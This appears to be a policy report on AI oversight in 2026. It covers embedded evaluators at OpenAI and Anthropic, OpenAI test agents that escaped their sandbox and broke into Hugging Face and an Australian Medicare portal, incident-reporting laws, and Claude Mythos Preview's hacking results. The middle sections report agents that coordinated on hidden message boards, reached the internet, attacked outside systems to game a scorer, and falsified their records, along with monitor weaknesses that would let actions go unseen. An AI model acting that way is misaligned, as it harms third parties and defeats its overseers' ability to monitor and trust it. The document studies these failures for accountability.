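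METR says it makes these compromises because it needs good working relationships. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that the organization accepts no payment for its risk assessments. It still can't do them without the companies' cooperation, but it does sometimes publish findings they won't like. In a review dated May 8, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the text.

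### Embedded evaluators

For the Frontier Risk Report, METR had to rely mostly on what the companies chose to share. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer with continuing access to its models and records, and can look for problems the company has not mentioned. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release comes too late, because a model can do harm while the company is still training it or using it internally. Such a test also reveals little about the company's own controls. Apollo had an interest in making this argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the attack on Hugging Face supports its point about timing.

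In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in an essay to embed evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match him. OpenAI had already tried a small version from July 21 to August 11, when METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring of AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied the two on site. OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public got a broad summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

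Anthropic went further on October 15. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of information such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. It may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* explains that this is the highest of three access levels and that METR is the only evaluator that has it. SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, is at the lowest level and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

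Anthropic redacted parts of METR's November report on Anthropic's research, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much wider right than the one described in October. The assessment may have run under separate terms. METR could freely share its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing.

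OpenAI's plans were narrower. In September it published seven principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) points out that one of them is time to fix problems before publication, which makes sense for a security flaw that others could exploit. OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

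Apollo Research has the longest stay of the assessors with a published schedule. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the publication terms, which let OpenAI ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

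By late November, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, had not yet started its six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, which *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* schedules to begin in early December. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish results about such models. The full report, including those results, goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public will learn only about released models, even though Apollo's case for embedding rests largely on what happens before release.

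METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed limits, but Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the work is less extensive than METR had proposed. Goodfire will study the internals of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

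Altman had promised employee-level access, but Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

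Both companies chose their own evaluators. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the way regulators permanently station inspectors in the largest banks, but those inspectors have the backing of a government agency.

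## The Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into computer systems outside the company. On June 18, an agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. From July 11 to 13, hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No human had told the agents to do this. The break-ins don't seem to have caused lasting harm, but they tested how quickly a developer notices that its agents are misbehaving, how soon it tells the victim, and whether anyone is ready to respond.

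### Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden text as proof. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents ran with weaker safeguards than the company's public models, in an environment meant to cut them off from the internet and from one another. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks may have no solution, but the agents rarely gave up. They found ways to communicate and to get online, and some eventually broke into outside services looking for anything that might help them pass.

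OpenAI had an early chance to stop the attack in late May, about six weeks beforehand, when one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5, after heavy agent activity had caused an outage. Its security staff closed a route they knew about, rebuilt the affected system and let the hacking tests resume. The leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board, and the agents had a new one by July 8.

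Hugging Face caught and contained the attack itself, and later pieced together more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face notified law enforcement and disclosed the intrusion publicly on July 16, without knowing who was responsible. On July 19, OpenAI received an alert about its own network, where agents had meanwhile gained control of a research cluster. Investigators linked the agents to the Hugging Face attack the next day, and OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public on July 21.

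Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's technical report that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI already had suitable monitors, which read the chain of thought of models in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but it had not switched them on for these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This probably overstates how well monitoring would have worked at the time, because OpenAI improved the monitors after the attack using what it had learned about this kind of behaviour, but even mediocre monitors would have had a better chance of catching the agents than none.

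OpenAI has since clarified when staff must pass on a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In July the agents had days to act, so this would be a large improvement if the monitors catch the problem. OpenAI eventually wants a system that stops the activity in severe cases without waiting for a person.

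### What METR and Redwood could investigate

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack.

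The agents were mostly trying to learn how the test would score them. They already had a way to produce the hidden text, but believed the scoring program would also check whether they had obtained it properly. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. Some agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and did it anyway. OpenAI also found that some agents declined to take part and a few tried to stop others from moving private data.

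Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the word "rogue". In Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, she argues that such language confuses autonomy with a faulty reward on a task the models were told to do. The evidence about the scoring supports her, since the agents were still trying to score well on the test. The distinction matters less for Hugging Face, whose systems were breached either way, or for whether OpenAI could tell what its agents were doing.

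The researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They were not paid, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. They read the message board and about 1,300 records of individual agents. This was far too much material for three people, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the records they assessed, an agent had falsified small parts of its account of what it had done.

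OpenAI set the scope of the outside investigation, which covered June 26 to July 13. It left out the earlier incidents in training, the later takeover of OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but the researchers write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they note in the report. They also admit they worried that a difficult experience would discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this worry affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

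Independent evidence shows what the agents did, but not why OpenAI failed to act in May or took until July 19 to notice the attack. The public depends on OpenAI's account for those questions, which matter most for preparedness. According to The Decoder, METR had already argued in July that companies should log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers.

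### Two pauses in training

After the attack, OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the slowdown on August 18. OpenAI used the two-week pause to strengthen and attack its own research systems. It also moved staff to security and alignment. On August 26, OpenAI still had its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

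In September another research model escaped, using a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and again paused training of its most capable models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, training resumed on October 1, so the pause began on September 20. OpenAI seems to have caught this escape much sooner than the ones in May, but its repairs over the summer had not prevented it.

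OpenAI justified the restart with a test of its own defences, in which teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments. The agents succeeded, using previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services to move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these problems, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It concluded that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, though it may have found routes that were harder to exploit or that its monitors would detect.

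Nobody outside OpenAI had to approve the restart, and the company explained it publicly only on October 23. The day before, METR and Redwood had described several further weaknesses they found in their pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told METR and Redwood it had repaired all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the repairs.

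OpenAI's pauses are better evidence that it is willing to stop than a written policy is, because it lost research time while close competitors carried on. But the pauses were short. A developer loses little ground to competitors by stopping for 11 days, so the pauses are little evidence of whether OpenAI would stop for six months.

### The Medicare portal

The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was working on an internal test about public spending on medicine. It found a way in after the portal denied it some information. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that it reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names. The portal held no patient records. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", but Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) notes that the break-in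 may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

Nobody noticed the Medicare break-in at the time, and OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face attack led the company to search through billions of old training and test runs. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages, OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by August 12. At 2.42 am on September 10, OpenAI emailed an address where members of the public can report security flaws.

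Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, did not see the email for almost 36 hours. Its security staff found it in a daily sweep of the inbox on Friday afternoon and began checking it properly on Monday. On Tuesday, September 15, they confirmed the flaw and rated the incident "low" in impact. They then told the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency, and took the portal offline. The flaw had stayed open for 88 days after the break-in.

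The table counts the delays in both cases, using Australian dates for Medicare, where the break-in happened early on June 19.

| Interval | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in to OpenAI's discovery | 9 days | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI's discovery to notice to the victim | 1 day | At least 29 days |
| Break-in to notice | 10 days | 83 days |
| Break-in to first public disclosure | 5 days, by Hugging Face | 97 days, by the government |

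The month OpenAI took to report the break-in after discovering it is the hardest part to excuse. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it was "validating and investigating the facts". A company has reason to confirm that its model was responsible before saying so, but the victim can check its own server logs, and it can't repair a flaw it doesn't know about. OpenAI also had better ways to reach the government than a public inbox, since Marles had met Sam Altman about a week before the email arrived.

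The government then took another nine days to inform the people who would have to make decisions. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute all heard on September 19. The institute had opened earlier that year, but the agency's security chief had not contacted it. An adviser to the minister suggested doing so, partly because "we will get asked when they were advised". The low rating made sense for the data involved but did not reflect how unusual the intruder was, or the chance that other agencies had had similar break-ins.

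Staff also worried about publicity. On September 18 the security chief said he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the break-in without the government's consent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the break-in on September 24.

An auditor had already found Services Australia unprepared for a significant cyber incident, Information Age reported in 2024. In 2026, the Department of Home Affairs had told agencies that advanced AI was cutting the time attackers need from days to hours. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that the department advised them to fix neglected basics rather than buy the newest models. The Medicare portal was an old, neglected system, and the government now plans to move its data elsewhere.

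### What the Australian inquiries concluded

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, began his testimony to a parliamentary committee on October 6 with an apology. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that he promised OpenAI would now notify affected organisations immediately and search its old tests back to November 2025. Kwon conceded that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the break-in without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

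The committee sent its early advice to Albanese on October 12. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), the committee advised that independent experts should work inside the leading developers and report incidents, and that companies should have to let security agencies see new models early as a condition of training them in Australia. The committee's final report makes 46 recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) says these include clear deadlines for reporting incidents and evaluators with "employee-like access" to a developer's systems. The committee would also stop regulators from penalising a company based on information it was required to report, though they could still investigate independently. Without some protection of this kind, a developer that searched hard for its own failures would mostly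 be collecting evidence for regulators to use against it.

A separate internal government review produced 18 recommendations, and Albanese accepted all of them on November 10. He promised mandatory reporting and a regulator that could impose significant penalties, but the published text is more tentative. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes a recommendation to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", and notes that the government withheld the review's findings. Without them, outsiders can't check how the review judged the government's own nine-day delay. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the document creates no duty and sets no start date. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

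OpenAI will probably face no penalty in Australia. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law, and that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The lack of a report doesn't show that no crime occurred, and Marles had said in September that the incident raised questions about whether one had. The government is now considering an offence of failing to prevent an AI system from carrying out such break-ins. Prosecutors would then not have to prove that anyone at the company intended the break-in.

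### Whether reporting laws would have helped

In Australia, OpenAI could decide whether to disclose a break-in. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged this to parliament and said they would welcome a legal duty to report, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. California, New York and the European Union have already written reporting duties, but those requirements are poorly suited to these cases.

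California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols*, by Jacobs, gives autonomous cyberattacks and deceptive behaviour by a model as examples, but the legal definition is narrower. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as theft of or tampering with a model's weights, or a loss of control, if someone dies or is injured. Deception counts only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

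The Hugging Face attack might meet the last definition, because some agents falsified records of their actions during a test that OpenAI had designed to measure hacking rather than deception. A lawyer could reply that the agents meant to fool a scoring program, not OpenAI, and that the attack fell far short of the law's threshold for a catastrophe. The law almost certainly does not cover the Medicare break-in, because the break-in hurt nobody and there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI.

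OpenAI's own proposals suggest the same gap. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security and compromise its confidential data. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that in November California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack, alleging a public nuisance and unfair competition. Both claims rest on general laws that long predate frontier AI.

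New York's RAISE Act gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident, but it doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027. Its final version largely follows California's approach, so it would leave much the same doubts about which incidents must be reported.

The EU AI Act has separate reporting duties for AI systems in sensitive uses and for powerful general-purpose models. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as those for screening job applicants, and normally gives them up to 15 days to report a serious incident. It doesn't fit an agent in a developer's internal test. The EU has also postponed the main high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, so Article 73 will have little to apply to before then, even if it formally takes effect sooner.

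Article 55, which the EU did not tie to the high-risk timetable, requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds time limits, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. But the Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as serious harm to people's health, property or critical infrastructure. It is also unclear how far the duty applies to models that a company has never put on the market. An internal research model drove the Hugging Face attack, although GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, also took part. The Medicare agent was unreleased too.

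The next table applies each rule as if it had been in force and had covered both incidents. It counts from July 20 and August 12, the dates by which OpenAI knew its agents were involved.

| Rule | Time limit | Report goes to | Last day, Hugging Face | Last day, Medicare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | August 4 | August 27 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | State authorities | July 23 | August 15 |
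| EU code of practice | 5 days | AI Office | July 25 | August 17 |

OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack on July 21. A report filed that day would have met any of these deadlines. Its email to Australia came two weeks after even the longest deadline.

A deadline that runs from discovery would still not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI found the Medicare break-in. It may even reward companies for not looking. A better rule would also require companies to monitor, as OpenAI now proposes for California, and would run the deadline from when any employee sees the warning signs. For the Hugging Face break-in, that might have been late May.

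These laws also require the report to go to a regulator, and neither a state office in California nor the AI Office in Brussels would necessarily have told Services Australia to close the flaw. The victim needs the warning most urgently, because only the victim can fix the flaw. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, says that attackers once took about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected vulnerability and now take about 10 hours. If that is even roughly right, a three-day delay in telling the victim gives attackers enough time to exploit the flaw.

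A legal deadline does not ensure that an organisation has the staff to meet it. Australia already requires public bodies to assess possible breaches of personal data within 30 days, and IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* reports that Services Australia missed that deadline in two successive years. From July 2019 to June 2025 it handled only 27% of confirmed breaches within the required time.

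Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, who wrote the first state AI safety laws, said in September that AI was likely to advance faster than government could act. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes the stopgap they proposed, an independently verified agreement among the companies on the pace of development.

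### One company's failure or the industry's

OpenAI told CBS News that the California lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI has a point about the agents' behaviour. Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had left their test environments and broken into three outside organisations. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, an article on the Ukrainian site bzh.life, briefly reports second-hand that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during a security test in May. METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving, most of them presumably much smaller.

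The slow response is harder to blame on the industry as a whole, because OpenAI's staff saw the warning signs in May and the company chose to wait a month before telling Australia. In a complaint, the attorney general counts 80 known incidents at OpenAI and blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

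These totals may partly reflect how hard OpenAI has looked. By early October it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of old records. Anthropic told the Australian committee that it had found no cases involving the country's government websites, but how reassuring that is depends on how thoroughly it searched. No law in force requires developers to search their old test runs.

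## Claude Mythos Preview and the defence of computer networks

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to, but a model that hacks well is also dangerous when people use it to carry out attacks. Models' hacking ability improved suddenly in the spring of 2026. On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in widely used software and turn them into working attacks, and withheld it from the public. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes the model's strength in hacking as a direct result of its general skill with code. Any developer that builds a model that is better at programming should therefore expect it to be better at hacking too, even if the developer doesn't intend that.

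### A simulated attack on a company

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, evaluated Mythos Preview the same month. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. These tasks test one skill at a time, while a real attacker must combine dozens of steps across many machines.

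AISI tests the whole sequence on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with a foothold inside and must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of 10 attempts.

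AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. That version also completed Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had solved Cooling Tower before.

The improvement from 16 steps to 22 matters more than its size may suggest, because an attacker needs only one complete run. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 83%.

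That calculation assumes that nobody reacts to the failures. The range had no defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. On a well-run network, defenders could notice the first clumsy attempt and stop the attack. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had gained access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The finding is still worrying for any organisation with systems as neglected as Australia's Medicare portal.

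### How fast hacking ability grew

AISI also estimates a time horizon for hacking, using an 80% success rate instead of METR's usual 50%. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. An agency that based its plans on the November estimate would have expected the horizon to multiply by about 2.8 in a year, whereas the February estimate implies about 5.9. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

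The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. The task lengths are less certain, because AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited how much text it could process on each. Without that limit, the best models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon.

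*The AI Security Landscape*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, argues that recent models follow the long-term trend rather than jumping ahead of it. It cites a largely correct forecast from early 2025 that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, would rise from about 60% to 87% in a year. But that test doesn't measure hacking, which AISI tested directly. AISI doesn't know whether the two models were a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

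### Who could use the model

Some people knew about the model before April 7. Anthropic had been using an early version since February to look for flaws in open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse. It had also been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with the US government, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it restricted the model because such abilities would soon spread and the software industry needed time to prepare.

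Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave launch partners access to Claude Mythos Preview. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

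The first group included few operators of essential services. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries and acknowledged that power, water, healthcare and communications had not been well represented. For the eight weeks before the expansion, most hospitals and water companies could benefit only indirectly, when a supplier with access fixed software they used. After it, roughly 200 organisations had access to the model, but Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

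Defenders could also lose access. The US government later used export controls to suspend all access to the successor model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that the company restored the model for a set of US organisations once the government approved. Security teams can now apply for the strongest versions through a verification programme. But a defender outside the United States that relies on such a model depends on decisions by both Anthropic and the US government.

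### What officials did

The US financial authorities reacted on the day of the announcement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called bank chiefs to the Treasury to make sure they knew of the danger and were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Many of the executives were already in Washington for an industry meeting. Sullivan & Cromwell infer that the warning resulted from Anthropic's talks with the government, which would explain why it came so quickly.

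Few banks received the warning directly. *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* describes a private briefing for the heads of five systemically important banks, those whose failure could endanger the financial system. Everyone else learned of the meeting from the press two days later. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) quotes Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirming that Bessent and Powell "went through the cyber risks". Nothing in these accounts suggests that the banks received an order or a deadline.

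In Britain, AISI published its test results and referred organisations to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on network defence. The recommended measures were familiar, such as regular updates, strict control over who can log in, and thorough records of network activity. The NCSC later published advice on using AI models to look for vulnerabilities. The response was sensible and quick, but small organisations may not have the staff to follow the advice.

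### From finding a flaw to fixing it everywhere

A flaw remains dangerous until someone has found it, written a fix, tested the fix, and installed it on every affected machine. AI has sped up finding flaws far more than the other steps.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (May 22, 2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in their software within about a month. Several found flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

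People still have to check what the model finds. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to reproduce the flaws in open-source software and judge how serious they are. By November 2, Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. The firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about one in six, and confirmed 94% of those. Most candidates are therefore probably real, but a confirmed flaw still needs a report that a programmer can act on.

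AI can help write fixes, and many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview for this. Companies patch their own code quickly. Customers used Claude Security, which scans a company's code and suggests repairs, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. Open-source software often depends on volunteers, who need an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. Some have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

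Anthropic's public count of flaws in open-source software shows the backlog. The table compares the November figures (Anthropic, 2026) with those in a May copy of the same page (Anthropic, 2026).

| Open-source flaws | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

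Between those dates, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and released about three fixes a day. The actual gap is somewhat smaller, because some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and some reports may be wrong, since Anthropic passed on more than half of them without an outside check. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* misreads these numbers by comparing the 97 patches, which were for open-source projects, with the 10,000 serious flaws found in the partners' own software.

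Testing takes time because a fix can break other programs that rely on the old behaviour. A supplier can test its product, but it can't reproduce every customer's combination of old and new systems. AI can probably help with this testing too, but the customer still has to decide whether to risk an interruption.

Systems are most exposed between the release of a fix and its installation, because attackers can use the published fix to find the flaw. In its technical account of Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes the model turning known but not yet widely patched flaws into working attacks. Defenders therefore have good reason to install fixes quickly, but this leaves less time to test them.

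### The outages of November 2026

A series of failures in November looked like the result. Banks and governments had already faced a similar emergency the month before. On October 21, organisations around the world rushed to fix flaws that AI systems had helped researchers find in PHP, a programming language used to build websites. IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?* reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency told organisations to install the fixes or take vulnerable systems offline.

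The table lists the main disruptions in November. The dates are from Kuo's *Patch Me If You Can* (2026), and most of the stated causes are from IBTimes UK.

| Date | Disruption | Stated cause | Link to hurried patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 12 | Microsoft 365, including Outlook and Teams | A network change exposed a defect in a fix that Microsoft had been installing since the summer | Partial |
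| November 13 | Flights across the US, for over four hours | A malfunction in the aviation regulator's network | None reported |
| November 16 | Several large US banks | A software bug, according to JPMorgan Chase | Supported by a senator's office |
| November 16 | United Airlines, for about 90 minutes | A technology problem | None reported |
| November 17 | Apple's iCloud and App Store | An internal update | Unclear |
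| November 17 | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | A botched patch, according to the senator's office | Supported by a senator's office |

The office of Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Fortune that botched patches were linked to the NSA and bank outages, according to *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026). Forlini also cites the Washington Sun's account that the NSA and bank chiefs had told Congress the same thing. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays that account too, so the articles rest on very few sources. The Reuters report in The Straits Times' *Patching in the AI age* is more careful, describing the causes as unclear and patching as a likely major factor.

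The explanation is plausible given the amount of work. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to the security firm Qualys. Few other organisations could do what Bank of America did, which was to hire 1,000 contractors to repair flaws exposed by Mythos, on top of 3,000 of its own staff.

Zvi mentions a different explanation, that AI use had overloaded the systems in some of the incidents, but none of the causes collected by IBTimes UK supports it. Officials and companies also found no evidence of a coordinated cyberattack.

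Security specialists disagree about how much blame the defenders deserve. Amit Shah, who runs the software company InstaLILY AI, calls the outages a failure of implementation, because the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems the patch will affect. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compares the outages to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, and expects the number of patches to fall once companies have fixed the underlying problems. His comparison holds if the patches prevent attacks, but attackers are known to have exploited 1,363 of the roughly 100,000 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, or about 1.4%. Many urgent patches may therefore have been unnecessary, though nobody could be sure beforehand which ones, and the share of vulnerabilities exploited could rise if attacks become cheaper.

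### What AISI could and could not do

Britain had useful evidence about Mythos Preview within weeks because it had begun preparing years earlier. The government set up AISI in 2023, and the institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in about its first two years. By the time Mythos Preview appeared, AISI had a suite of tasks at several levels of difficulty, human completion times for many of them, results for older models, and two working cyber ranges.

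Running the tests is cheap by a government's standards. A full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, so ten cost less than $1,000. The main expense is employing specialists who can design a realistic network, time human experts on long tasks, and replace the tests when they become too easy for new models. AISI is now building ranges with active defenders, which it needs to answer the question it couldn't answer in April.

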